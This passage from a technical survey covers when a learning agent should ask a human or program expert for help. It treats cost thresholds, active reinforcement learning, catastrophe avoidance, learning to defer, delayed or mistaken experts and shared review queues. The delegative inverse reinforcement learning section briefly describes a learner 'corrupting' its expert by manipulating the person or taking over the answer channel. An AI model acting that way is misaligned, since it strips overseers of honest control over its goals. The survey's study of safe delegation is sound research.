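Chow's rule leaves out this lasting benefit, because it compares the cost of a query only with the error that the query prevents immediately. To include it, let q be the cost of a query, e the cost of an error and p the chance of an error, as before. Let k be the number of answers the robot needs to master a situation, and n the number of times it will meet that situation. Never asking costs n × p × e. If n is at least k, asking until the robot has learned costs k × q. Asking is therefore cheaper when

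p > (q/e) × (k/n).

If the robot meets the situation exactly k times, this is Chow's threshold. The threshold falls as n grows. With q/e at 0.1 and k at 20, it takes these values:

| Times the robot will meet the situation | Error rate above which asking pays |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 40 | 5% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose the robot makes a mistake on 5% of its trips up a ramp. Under Chow's rule it should not ask, because a query costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5. But if it uses the ramp ten times a day for a year, never asking costs 1,825, while learning from the expert costs 20. If builders will remove the ramp in two days, never asking costs 10 and learning still costs 20.

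The robot's error rate and camera images are the same in both cases, so neither a rejection model nor a novelty score can distinguish them. The density ratio doesn't measure recurrence either. It is 10 for a location that accounts for 10% of new decisions and 1% of old ones, and also for a location that accounts for 0.1% and 0.01%. At 1,000 decisions a day, the robot makes 100 at the first location and one at the second. A designer has to estimate recurrence separately, for example from the delivery schedule.

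The formula treats learning as sudden, although it is usually gradual, and k is hard to know in advance. The designer must also decide what counts as the same situation. If what the robot learns at one kerb applies at all the others, n includes every future kerb crossing, and it may be worth asking even at a kerb the robot will never see again.

### Paying to see a reward

The operator's help at a kerb prevents an error as well as teaching the robot, whereas the whole value of a reward label lies in later decisions. Active reinforcement learning, the setting that Krueger and colleagues proposed, isolates this value. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define the learner's total return as the sum over all steps of

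R(s_t, a_t) − c × i_t,

where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for action a_t in state s_t, c is the cost of a query, and i_t is 1 if the learner pays to see that reward and 0 otherwise. Schulze and Evans give the example of a trial of two treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and at some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money.

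An answer that cannot change any later action is worth nothing. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems in which the learner knows where each action leads but doesn't know the rewards. In *Late Fork*, the learner passes through a fixed series of states and then chooses between two actions. It should ask only about those two actions, because it will collect the earlier rewards whatever it does. In *Early Fork*, the choice comes first and each option leads down a fixed path. The learner should ask everywhere, because every reward along a path contributes to the value of choosing it.

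If all the delivery robot's routes begin with the same corridor, learning how good or bad that corridor is cannot help it choose a route. A query rule based on uncertainty or novelty might still make the robot query the expert many times there.

### Why ordinary exploration never asks

Reinforcement learning has well-established methods for trying uncertain actions, but they fail when the learner must pay to see a reward. *Optimism* plans as if uncertain rewards were high. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible version of the environment at random and plans as if it were the real one. Both methods treat rewards as known when planning, so their plans never include paying to see one. A learner that estimates the value of each action by trial and error also learns not to ask, because asking always lowers an action's immediate return by c.

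Calculating the benefit of only one more answer can also fail, because a learner that relies on this calculation stops asking too soon, as Krueger and colleagues point out. Suppose route A has succeeded on 7 of 10 labelled trips and route B on 5 of 9. Even if the next label for B is a success, B's record rises only to 6 of 10 and the robot still prefers A. One more answer therefore appears to be worth nothing, although several might show that B is better.

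Their alternative is the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. In the version that Schulze and Evans use, the learner asks while

c × m < (episodes left) × (possible gain per episode),

where m is the number of answers it would take to change the learner's mind about the best policy. If c is 0.5, m is 10 and the possible gain is 0.3 per episode, the learner asks when at least 17 episodes remain. With 16 left, it stops. The number of remaining episodes plays the same role here as n does for the robot.

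Krueger and colleagues also show that in the simplest case, a repeated choice between fixed options, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then never again. If the learner doesn't ask, it enters the next round with the same information and fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so asking cannot have become more worthwhile. The argument depends on the options staying the same, so a robot that reaches a new courtyard may have good reason to start asking again.

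### Planning queries in small problems

Schulze and Evans built BAMCP++, a planner that simulates many possible futures, including the answers the learner might receive and how it would use them. They tested it on Late Fork with two unavoidable steps before the choice, a query cost of 0.5 and 20 episodes. The planner asked at the fork with positive probability and never at the unavoidable steps.

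They compared it with the mind-changing heuristic and with First-N, which asks about each action in each state the first N times the learner takes it. First-N amounts to a novelty rule based on visit counts. The average returns in some of their tests were as follows, where the highest possible return in a Fork problem equals the number of episodes:

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
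|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with five states | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork with longer paths, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

Planning helped most when the learner had little time to make up for a wasted query. With 50 episodes, First-N could query indiscriminately and still recover, while the planner had to search a much larger set of futures with the same number of simulations. The choice of problems also favored First-N, because all the rewards were about equally noisy and a single value of N suited them. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the learner would need many more labels for those.

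Planning was difficult even in a very simple problem. With 15 rounds and two options that gave a reward 20% and 80% of the time, asking in the first round was the right decision, but after 100,000 simulations BAMCP++ still estimated that not asking was better. A query is worthwhile only if the learner then uses the answer well in nearly every remaining round, and in most simulated futures the learner makes mistakes.

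### When one error ends the run

Active reinforcement learning lets the learner try an action and then accept a penalty to find out how good it was. This doesn't help if the action does irreversible damage, such as destroying a robot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. It can't guarantee a good result by trial and error, but it can with one query to an expert who knows the difference.

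Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner whose only aim is to avoid such errors. Let μ_t be the chance that its action at step t avoids a catastrophe, if none has happened yet. Its chance of surviving all T steps is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

Most learning theory adds up losses and requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. That is far too weak here, because a robot that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the expert's chance of surviving the whole run minus the learner's, and require it to approach zero as the run length T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the learner queries the expert to approach zero, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

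This regret is also small whenever the expert is likely to fail. If the expert has a 1% chance of surviving a run, the learner's regret cannot exceed 0.01, even if the learner is certain to fail. In a conference presentation of the work, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) avoided this weakness by comparing the logarithms of the two products instead.

### What makes a safe answer reusable

The learner cannot ask about every input, so it must infer something from earlier answers. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the expert recommends for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the answer for x′ at x reduces safety by at most

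L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, reusing the answer adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the features used to measure distance. If the robot's features barely distinguish a loading bay from a corridor, the distance between them is tiny, even though the safe actions may be very different. The theorem requires only that suitable features exist, but a practical rule has to measure distance with the features it has.

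Plaut and colleagues proved that with local generalisation but no further restrictions, a learner whose query rate approaches zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the expert never would. An unrestricted expert might act differently in so many small regions that its answers in one region reveal little about the next.

The positive result therefore requires that the learner know a set of policies that includes the expert's, and that this set be simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

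- The set has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which measures how many mistakes an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner.
- The set has finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign every combination of two answers, and the inputs come from distributions that do not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

The difference is clear for a robot that must brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. An opponent can force mistakes indefinitely by choosing distances in the range that is still uncertain. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. Spreading out the inputs prevents the opponent from choosing distances in an ever narrower range.

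Under either condition, the learner can limit how many errors it makes by following an ordinary learning algorithm, and limit how bad each one is by asking the expert about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose it makes 100 errors, but each time it takes an action the expert recommended for an input at most 0.0001 away. If L is 0.5, the errors together add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

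This is the best theoretical justification for using novelty to decide when to ask. It applies when a learner cannot risk finding out where it errs and has a distance measure that reflects safety. Neither condition holds in CoinRun, where the learner can fail and try again, and its features probably omit the coin.

### Extending the guarantee to reward

A delivery robot that never moves avoids most catastrophes but makes no deliveries. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the guarantee to total reward in environments where some states are impossible to leave. They compare the learner's run with a separate run by the expert from the same starting state. Some earlier theory compared the learner with a good policy only in the states the learner had reached. By that measure, a learner already in Hell, where no action is better than any other, performs perfectly.

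They prove that the learner's shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of steps, as does the number of queries. The bound on the shortfall is proportional to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is now the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The bound on the average shortfall per step therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n + 2)). With one dimension, halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, it takes about 4.2 million times as many. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle without promising useful performance within a robot's lifetime. The bound covers the worst case, and inputs that vary in only a few important ways might be much easier.

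### Delegating to an expert who knows the goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a goal from someone's behaviour. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds queries, so at any step the learner can either act or let an expert, called the advisor, choose the action. The expert knows how the environment works and what the rewards are. The learner initially knows neither, so it learns about the goal and about which actions are safe by watching the expert's choices.

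The learner starts with a list of possible environments and goals, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities after every observation. If the list includes the true environment and goal, the learner obtains nearly all the achievable value as its planning horizon grows. The expert can make mistakes but must rarely choose damaging actions, and there is still a small probability that it falls into a trap.

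A reader's comment on the essay explains the delegation threshold. Let t be the planning horizon and β a measure of how reliably the expert chooses well. The learner delegates when its expected long-run loss from acting alone exceeds 1/(β × t^(1/x)), for some number x that the designer must choose. There are then two sources of loss:

- The learner acts alone on up to about t steps, for a total loss of about t^(1 − 1/x)/β.
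- It delegates on at most about t^(2/x) steps, each with a loss of about 1/β because the expert is imperfect, for a total of about t^(2/x)/β.

A larger x reduces the loss from delegating but increases the loss from acting alone. The two losses are equal when x is 3, at about t^(2/3)/β each. With a horizon of a million steps, the learner would delegate up to about 10,000 times. The threshold is proportional to 1/t^(1/3), so a learner with a longer horizon should ask more readily, as the robot should on a ramp it will use all year.

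The loss disappears only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). This requirement is strong where one bad choice can ruin everything, but mild where each choice affects only the next reward, because a single choice then accounts for about a millionth of the total value over a million steps.

The learner must also avoid corrupting the expert. In the essay, an expert is *corrupt* if the answers no longer reflect the goal, for example because the learner has manipulated the person or gained control of the channel that carries the answers. The proof assumes that an uncorrupted expert will give up almost anything to avoid becoming corrupt. The essay describes this assumption as unrealistically strong.

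Plaut and colleagues compare their follow-up with a related delegation result that Vanessa Kosoy published in 2019. The four results make very different assumptions about the expert:

| Setting | What the expert must be like | What the learner needs | How well the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe | Has a fixed policy, which may be imperfect; answers carry over to similar inputs | A learnable set of policies that includes the expert's | Survives nearly as often as the expert |
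| Reward with irreversible errors | The same | The same | Earns nearly as much per step as the expert |
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Knows the environment and the goal, rarely makes costly choices, strongly avoids corruption | A list of possibilities that includes the truth | Nearly the best possible |
| Kosoy's 2019 result | Takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one | A finite list of possibilities and finitely many states | Nearly the best possible |

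The last two results let the learner surpass its expert, but they require a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. For a real street, nobody can write such a list or do the calculations it would involve. The first two results avoid the list, but the learner inherits the expert's mistakes. If the operator causes a crash on 1% of runs, the learner's risk is guaranteed to approach 1%. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers an expert who is uncertain about the environment. If the expert's beliefs are calibrated, the learner does about as well as anyone could with those beliefs.

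### Handing over partway through an answer

A language model can often wait before asking for help, because an unfinished answer usually does no harm. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can stop partway through an answer and hand the task to a larger one. Deciding when to hand over is an *optimal stopping* problem, meaning a choice of when to stop collecting evidence and act.

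After each token, the system estimates b, the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. Let s be the probability that the large model would be right, κ the cost of each token from the small model, and m the number of tokens left to write. If the only alternative is for the small model to finish by itself, it should hand over when

b < s − q/e + mκ/e.

With a perfect expert and no tokens left, this is Chow's rule, since b is one minus the probability of error.

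This threshold is too high early on because it ignores the option of handing over later. One more token may show whether the small model is likely to be right. In Shaikh's simulation, an answer has 40 tokens, and the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each token. The small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. The simple threshold is 0.83 at the first token, so the small model hands over 62% of tasks immediately. The best threshold at each token, calculated backwards from the last one, starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08 and jumps to 0.75 at the end.

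| Rule in the simulation | Accuracy | Compute cost per task | Tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best threshold at each token | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The accuracies above 90% partly reflect the assumption that the large model does equally well on easy and hard tasks, so the comparison between the two thresholds is more informative. Waiting is worthwhile only if the cost per token is low. When Shaikh raised it to 0.02, the best policy was to hand over at the start.

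A robot that waits another second before calling the operator may go over the kerb, so the downside of waiting includes the chance that help will arrive too late.

### The test on programming tasks

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. A simple statistical model estimated b from running averages of the small model's uncertainty. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%.

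Handing tasks to the large model whenever b fell below 0.5 raised accuracy to 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through an answer. Shaikh also tested letting the small model finish every answer and then handing over the least confident ones. That method generated 21,273 tokens to reach 75% accuracy, while stopping early took 14,841, or 30.2% fewer. Stopping early even used slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because abandoning answers saved slightly more tokens than the large model added.

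Counting tokens overstates the saving, however, because tokens from the large model cost more. If each costs 4.7 times as much, in line with the number of parameters, and the large model writes about the same amount under both methods, the saving would be about 15%. Stopping early would also cost considerably more than using the small model alone.

The test supports monitoring a model for signs of trouble while it works. The estimate of b became more accurate as the answer got longer, and by the end it ranked a random success above a random failure about 76% of the time. However, the test covered only one pair of models on one set of tasks. It also used a constant threshold, so it does not show how much the thresholds from optimal stopping would add.

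Of the 97 tasks the small model failed, the large model solved 54 and failed the other 43. Even if the small model's failures could be predicted perfectly, 44% of queries to the large model would be wasted.

Confident mistakes cause the opposite problem. When Shaikh gave 30% of failing answers in the simulation the same uncertainty signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. Shaikh proves that at the simple threshold, the extra cost from an inaccurate b is at most e times its average error. Improving the estimate may therefore help more than refining the threshold.

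### The cost of help in YRC-Bench

Each of these methods needs a cost for a query, but its size varies between users. YRC-Bench, a set of test environments for learners that can hand control to an expert and take it back, therefore scores each rule at several costs. Danesh and colleagues set the cost of one step of expert control to

α × (the expert's average reward per step),

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 10 in 50 steps, its average is 0.2, so with α at 0.5 each step of help costs 0.1. Letting the expert do the whole task then earns a net return of 5, and with α at 1 it earns nothing.

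The final score is the area under the curve of net return against α, measured at six values of α from 1/6 to 1. An expert who always has control keeps an average of 42% of the full return across these values, so always asking scores higher than never asking only if the learner earns less than 42% of the expert's return. The area gives every value of α the same weight, so the low end of the curve is more useful to users who can get help easily or whose errors are dangerous.

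The benchmark includes grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The experts are trained policies, except in the robot tasks, where they are programs written for each task.

### Tuning a rule without the expert

Because the learner trains without the expert or the new environment, there is nothing obvious to tune a threshold on. Danesh and colleagues recreate the situation inside the training environment:

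1. Train a weaker learner with the same algorithm on only a few of the training tasks.
2. Let it attempt the full range of training tasks, with the original learner acting as the expert.
3. Run the weaker learner 64 times and record the score at each decision. Use every tenth percentile of these scores as a candidate threshold.
4. Choose the threshold with the best result.

The weaker learner should do about as badly in training as the original learner will do in the test. In practice, they accepted one that earned no more than half the original learner's training return and no more than five times its test return. If the original earns 8 in training and 2 in the test, a weaker learner that earns 4 is acceptable, although 4 is twice the original's test return. The designer also has to know roughly how well the original learner will do in the test, which requires some experience of the new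 conditions.

Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not train a suitable weaker learner. The tuning method had worked poorly in many of these, so the published comparisons probably overstate how widely it works.

### How 23 methods compared

In the first version of the study, from early 2025, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments. Three were fixed rules: always ask, never ask, and toss a coin at every step. Another asked at random with a tuned probability. Five used the learner's confidence, and seven used Deep SVDD with different inputs. The remaining seven were trained by reinforcement learning with access to the expert and the test conditions, and served as an upper limit on what was achievable.

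No practical method was best in more than three environments. If chance decided which of the 16 practical methods won each environment, the most frequent winner would usually have at least three wins, so three wins are no reason to prefer a method.

Tuned methods performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, and the three fixed rules did in the other five. As in the CoinRun study, random asking was a strong baseline. When the probability of asking was tuned, it beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

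The version published later in 2025, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), renames the setting YRC-0 and defines it as one with no expert interaction during training. It keeps tuning on simulated conditions. It also presents splitting a method into two parts, one that proposes candidate rules and one that chooses between them, as a way to find out why the method fails.

### Why simple thresholds fell short

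Danesh and colleagues used that separation in the first version. They took the best practical method in each environment and first changed only how it chose a threshold, using the real test conditions instead of the simulated ones. This made little difference except in two video games, including CoinRun. They then replaced the candidate rules with ones trained by reinforcement learning in the test conditions, but still chose between them using the simulated conditions. Performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

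They concluded that simple scores with thresholds are too restricted. The first replacement supports this, because even a threshold chosen with full knowledge of the test usually did little better. A better threshold cannot help much when the score ranks the wrong decisions highest.

The second replacement is harder to interpret because the trained rules were more flexible but also learned from the real expert and test environment, which a designer normally cannot use. A fairer test would be to train a flexible rule with the weaker learner and the stand-in expert, then test it unchanged. Danesh and colleagues describe training without access to the test conditions as a promising direction.

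The trained rules also had a more suitable objective, because they were trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the net return over the whole run. But they still did not account for the lasting value of answers, because the learner's policy stayed fixed and the learner needed the same help in every run.

The benchmark also uses the same cost for every step of help at a given α. Danesh and colleagues note that real costs depend on the situation and change over time. A question may be a small burden for an operator who is already watching, but a much larger one if it interrupts other work.

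## Experts who are slow, busy or mistaken

Most query rules assume, like YRC-Bench, that every request for help carries the same penalty. They also assume that the expert answers at once and is always right. Simulated experts fit these assumptions best. The expert was a program or trained network in CoinRun and YRC-Bench, in the tests of SafeDAgger and AIM, and in most tests of RND-DAgger. These experts answered instantly but were not always right, and AIM's expert succeeded on only 84% of its drives. People provided the help in the ThriftyDAgger user study and in the robot tests of VICE-RAQ and AutoIntervene. Results with simulated experts may overstate how well a rule would work with a tired or distracted person, and Cai and colleagues warn that human demonstrations may be faulty.

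### When the expert is sometimes wrong

Learning to defer adds the expert's expected loss to the cost of a query. Let p_expert be the probability that the expert gets the current input wrong. If the expert's errors cost as much as the learner's, asking is cheaper when

p > q/e + p_expert.

For the delivery robot, q/e is 0.1, so an operator who errs 5% of the time raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15. On a ramp where the robot errs 12% of the time, its expected loss is 1.2 if it acts alone and 1.5 if it asks. With the old threshold, it would still ask there, adding 0.3 to its expected loss each time. Courtyard queries remain worthwhile, although the daily loss from asking there rises from 280 to 330. If the operator erred 20% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.30 and asking in the courtyard would no longer reduce the loss.

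According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, a learner should query an expert only if the expected reduction in loss, given the input, exceeds the expert's fee. The expert's average error rate is not enough to apply this condition, because the rate can vary with the input. An operator who errs on 5% of all queries may still err on 35% of those from an unlit tunnel.

Mistakes do further damage if the learner trains on the answers. Suppose the robot learns to cross kerbs from 20 answers. If one is wrong by chance, the other 19 can outweigh it, but an operator who misunderstands kerbs will get all 20 wrong, and the robot will repeat the mistake. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated both kinds of expert. One sometimes chose the best option and otherwise picked among the others at random. At worst, its data left the learner no better off. The other sometimes chose what would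 have been best in a different environment. When it did so often, the learner did worse than with no expert data.

### Learning from imperfect controllers

Factories and aircraft often already have a controller that works but is not optimal. In May 2026, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared five ways of using such a controller as the expert in reinforcement learning:

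- *IBRL* estimates the future reward from the expert's action and from the learner's, and takes the higher one.
- *JSRL-curriculum* lets the expert start each run and hand over to the learner, earlier and earlier as training continues.
- *JSRL-training-time* gives the expert control for the first part of training and the learner control for the rest.
- *Residual SAC* adds a limited correction to the expert's action.
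- *EDGE*, their own method, chooses between the two actions at random, favouring the one with the higher estimate. It lowers estimates that are uncertain.

All five used the same underlying learning algorithm, and the expert was available at every step for free. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the expert's mistakes without any effect of price or delay. The returns after a million training steps were as follows:

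| Method | Aircraft flying a circle | Water tanks | Glass furnace | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 4,766 | 246 | 4,315 | 291 |
| Learning without an expert | −6,099 | 243 | 5,406 | 667 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 239 | 5,413 | 814 |
| JSRL-curriculum | 9,291 | 239 | 5,405 | 818 |
| JSRL-training-time | 9,651 | 237 | 5,409 | 774 |
| Residual SAC | 3,211 | 250 | 5,424 | 739 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 243 | 5,416 | 751 |

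No method was best on every task. On the aircraft, four of the five earned roughly twice the return of a mediocre expert, which they could do because they learn from rewards instead of copying the expert's actions. According to the paper, no method beat the controller on the tanks or the furnace, but in its own figures all five beat it on the furnace by about 25%. The figures support the narrower conclusion that having an expert added little to ordinary reinforcement learning on those two tasks.

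Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways the methods fail. One is a *critic blind spot*, which can develop in IBRL. Wherever the critic rates the expert's action higher, IBRL never tries the learner's action, so the critic's estimate for that action goes out of date while the learner continues to train on it. This would explain why IBRL did slightly worse on the tanks than learning without an expert. The effect did not appear on the furnace, where the expert was weaker.

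Residual SAC suffers from *residual saturation*, meaning that its correction is too small to make up for a bad expert. This hurt its performance on the aircraft. With a nearly optimal expert, the same limit helps, because the learner matches the expert from the start.

The third failure, *warm-start buffer poisoning*, appeared in tests with deliberately worsened experts. JSRL-training-time fills its buffer with the expert's early behaviour and gets no further help. With a badly tuned aircraft controller, its return was −6,590. EDGE did better at −4,745, but that is far below the roughly 6,230 it reached with the properly tuned controller after the same 300,000 steps.

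After training, one further test added a constant error to the expert's actions, and another added noise to the learner's observations. On the aircraft, Residual SAC was the only one of the five methods whose return stayed positive in these tests, although it had the lowest return without the disturbances.

They use these results to advise designers. They recommend Residual SAC if the expert achieves at least 90% of what reinforcement learning achieves alone and a mistake cannot end the run. If a crash can end the run or the expert may be badly tuned, they recommend JSRL-curriculum or EDGE. This advice is based on four tasks and still needs testing on others.

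A rule that always asks above a fixed threshold has a similar problem, because when the expert takes over, the learner can't find out whether it would have managed alone. Occasionally letting the learner act can show whether it would. In shorter runs on the aircraft, a version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher estimate had a return of 2,293, while one that chose randomly, as EDGE does, had a return of 6,109. IBRL reached 9,536 with longer training, which suggests that always taking the action with the higher estimate may slow learning more than it limits the final result.

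### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several experts must decide whom to ask as well as when. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, if queries are free, the learner does best by comparing its own accuracy on an input with that of the most accurate expert for that input. If experts charge different prices, the learner should choose the expert whose price plus expected loss from errors is lowest.

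Suppose a remote operator charges 1 and errs 5% of the time, while a technician charges 2 and errs 1% of the time. With an error penalty of 10, the operator's expected total is 1.5 and the technician's is 2.1, so the robot should call the operator. If the robot is carrying something fragile and the penalty is 100, the totals are 6 and 3, so it should call the technician. The robot can't choose between the two experts using only a single threshold on its own risk.

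*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) considers expert policies that are each good in different situations, and points out that a single bad expert can make a fixed mixture of them bad. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) presents a method that chooses the expert by its estimated performance in the current state, and criticises earlier work for choosing at random.

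The gain from choosing the right expert can be large. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained simulated robots on comparisons from four artificial teachers, each with expertise in a different part of the task. Asking the teacher with the most relevant expertise instead of a random one raised a walking robot's reward from 259 to 890. Reward on a pole-balancing task rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because results varied so much across the five runs. In both tasks, the system did not have to learn which teacher was best for each question.

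Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that having to learn which expert to trust can seriously degrade the learner's own predictions. Their remedy picks one reliable expert for each example, which brings the problem close to the single-expert case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method on three groups of human image labels, with average accuracies between 43% and 45%. The experts the method selected were right substantially more often than experts chosen uniformly at random, so experts with similar averages can still differ usefully from image to image.

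The most accurate expert is not always the most informative. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model a teacher who prefers item i to item j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of i − value of j))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. A nearly perfect teacher always prefers the better item, whether it is better by 1 or by 5. A teacher with β = 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so repeated answers also reveal the size of the difference. In their simulated tests, a planner that chose both when to ask and whom to ask earned more than one that got a random teacher.

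### Novice and experienced operators

People differ in similar ways. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new place to go. The recordings were identical until the intervention, and the researchers then continued the simulation from there to see how much each intervention helped.

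Novices stepped in earlier than other operators, usually as soon as the robot stopped or neared an obstacle. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself. Robots helped by experienced and intermediate operators explored more than robots left alone. Help from novices made no significant difference on average, and some of it made things worse. In one tunnel, the unaided robot did better than the robots that had help.

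Confidence was a poor guide to ability. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate ones at 4.2. Only five participants were experienced, and only 19 of the 27 gave complete confidence ratings, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a robot that chose its helper by confidence would not have favored experienced operators over novices.

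### Learning when help will be useful

Data from those tunnels helped train the alert rule that reduced interruptions and workload for people supervising a four-legged robot. In the November 2026 paper, Jiang and colleagues trained the rule by *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded runs without trying new actions. They used 134 runs and added artificial interventions to make the data more varied.

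At each moment, the system chooses between carrying on and alerting the operator. It also learns to predict, from recent movement, progress and a local map, how much the robot will achieve alone and how much an intervention will help. In training, the reward is 1 for a step that adds explored area and −1 for one that does not. An alert followed by an intervention and progress receives a reward between 6 and 11. If nobody responds to an alert, the reward is −1 if the robot makes progress anyway and 1 if it stays stuck.

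These rewards can credit an intervention with progress the robot would have made alone. To check whether the interventions themselves helped, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help under closely matched conditions. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

They compared novice and experienced operators only in simulation, using models of how each group had intervened in the tunnels:

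| Alert rule | Area explored, experienced | Area explored, novice | Recovery time, experienced | Recovery time, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on movement and progress | 199 m² | 190 m² | 71 s | 101 s |
| Fixed thresholds on the two predictions | 219 m² | 205 m² | 44 s | 64 s |
| Learned rule | 232 m² | 217 m² | 29 s | 41 s |

The learned rule helped both novices and experienced operators. Novices gained slightly less area than experienced operators, but their recovery time fell by more. More than half of the gain in area came from replacing thresholds on movement with thresholds on predicted progress and predicted benefit. With a movement threshold, the robot calls someone whenever it has been still for long enough, even if that person probably cannot help.

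With the 20 real participants, the learned rule led to more exploration with fewer alerts, and the share of alerts that led to an intervention and then to progress rose from 47% to 63%. Recovery time fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of these participants were novices, so the evidence that experienced operators benefit comes from simulated users who respond immediately.

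### Late answers

The effect of a delay on the threshold depends on whether the robot can wait safely. Suppose the delivery robot stops while it waits, and each second of waiting adds a penalty of 0.05. A 30-second delay raises the total penalty for a query from 1 to 2.5. With an operator who errs 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so asking in the courtyard has no net benefit.

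If the robot cannot stop, it must ask earlier. AIM's predicted value is about 1% lower for each step remaining before a danger that is certain to occur, so a threshold of 0.90 gives about ten steps of warning. If the operator needs 50 steps to respond, the threshold must fall to about 0.61, which probably means more false alarms.

Late takeovers also make poorer training data. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. An expert who takes over just before the crash shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. They also trained policies for a simulated humanoid by HG-DAgger, with a program as the expert and equal amounts of data for each length of delay. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. TimelyDAgger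 showed that takeovers can also come too early, so the best moment to start recording is after the policy begins to go wrong but before the damage accumulates.

Their remedy is to have the expert rate how late each intervention was, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that was already unavoidable. The system uses the ratings to estimate which earlier actions led to the trouble, then trains the policy to avoid them. Human experts supervised the driving tests. On a simulated highway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection, the difference was smaller, 40% compared with 45%.

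### When many queries share one expert

A busy expert also answers late, but the learner's own queries cause part of the delay. Content moderation is an extreme example. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They criticise fixed thresholds for ignoring changes in the number of posts and available reviewers. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from not reviewing it exceeds an estimate of the delay it would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting.

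In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model that shares a queue of human experts. The model gives each answer a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to the queue. There is a fee for each review, a cost for every question waiting at each step, and a penalty for each wrong answer. The best rule sends a question to the experts when

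p > M(b)/e,

where b is the number of questions already waiting. M(b) is the fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more question. This is Chow's rule with a price that rises with the queue.

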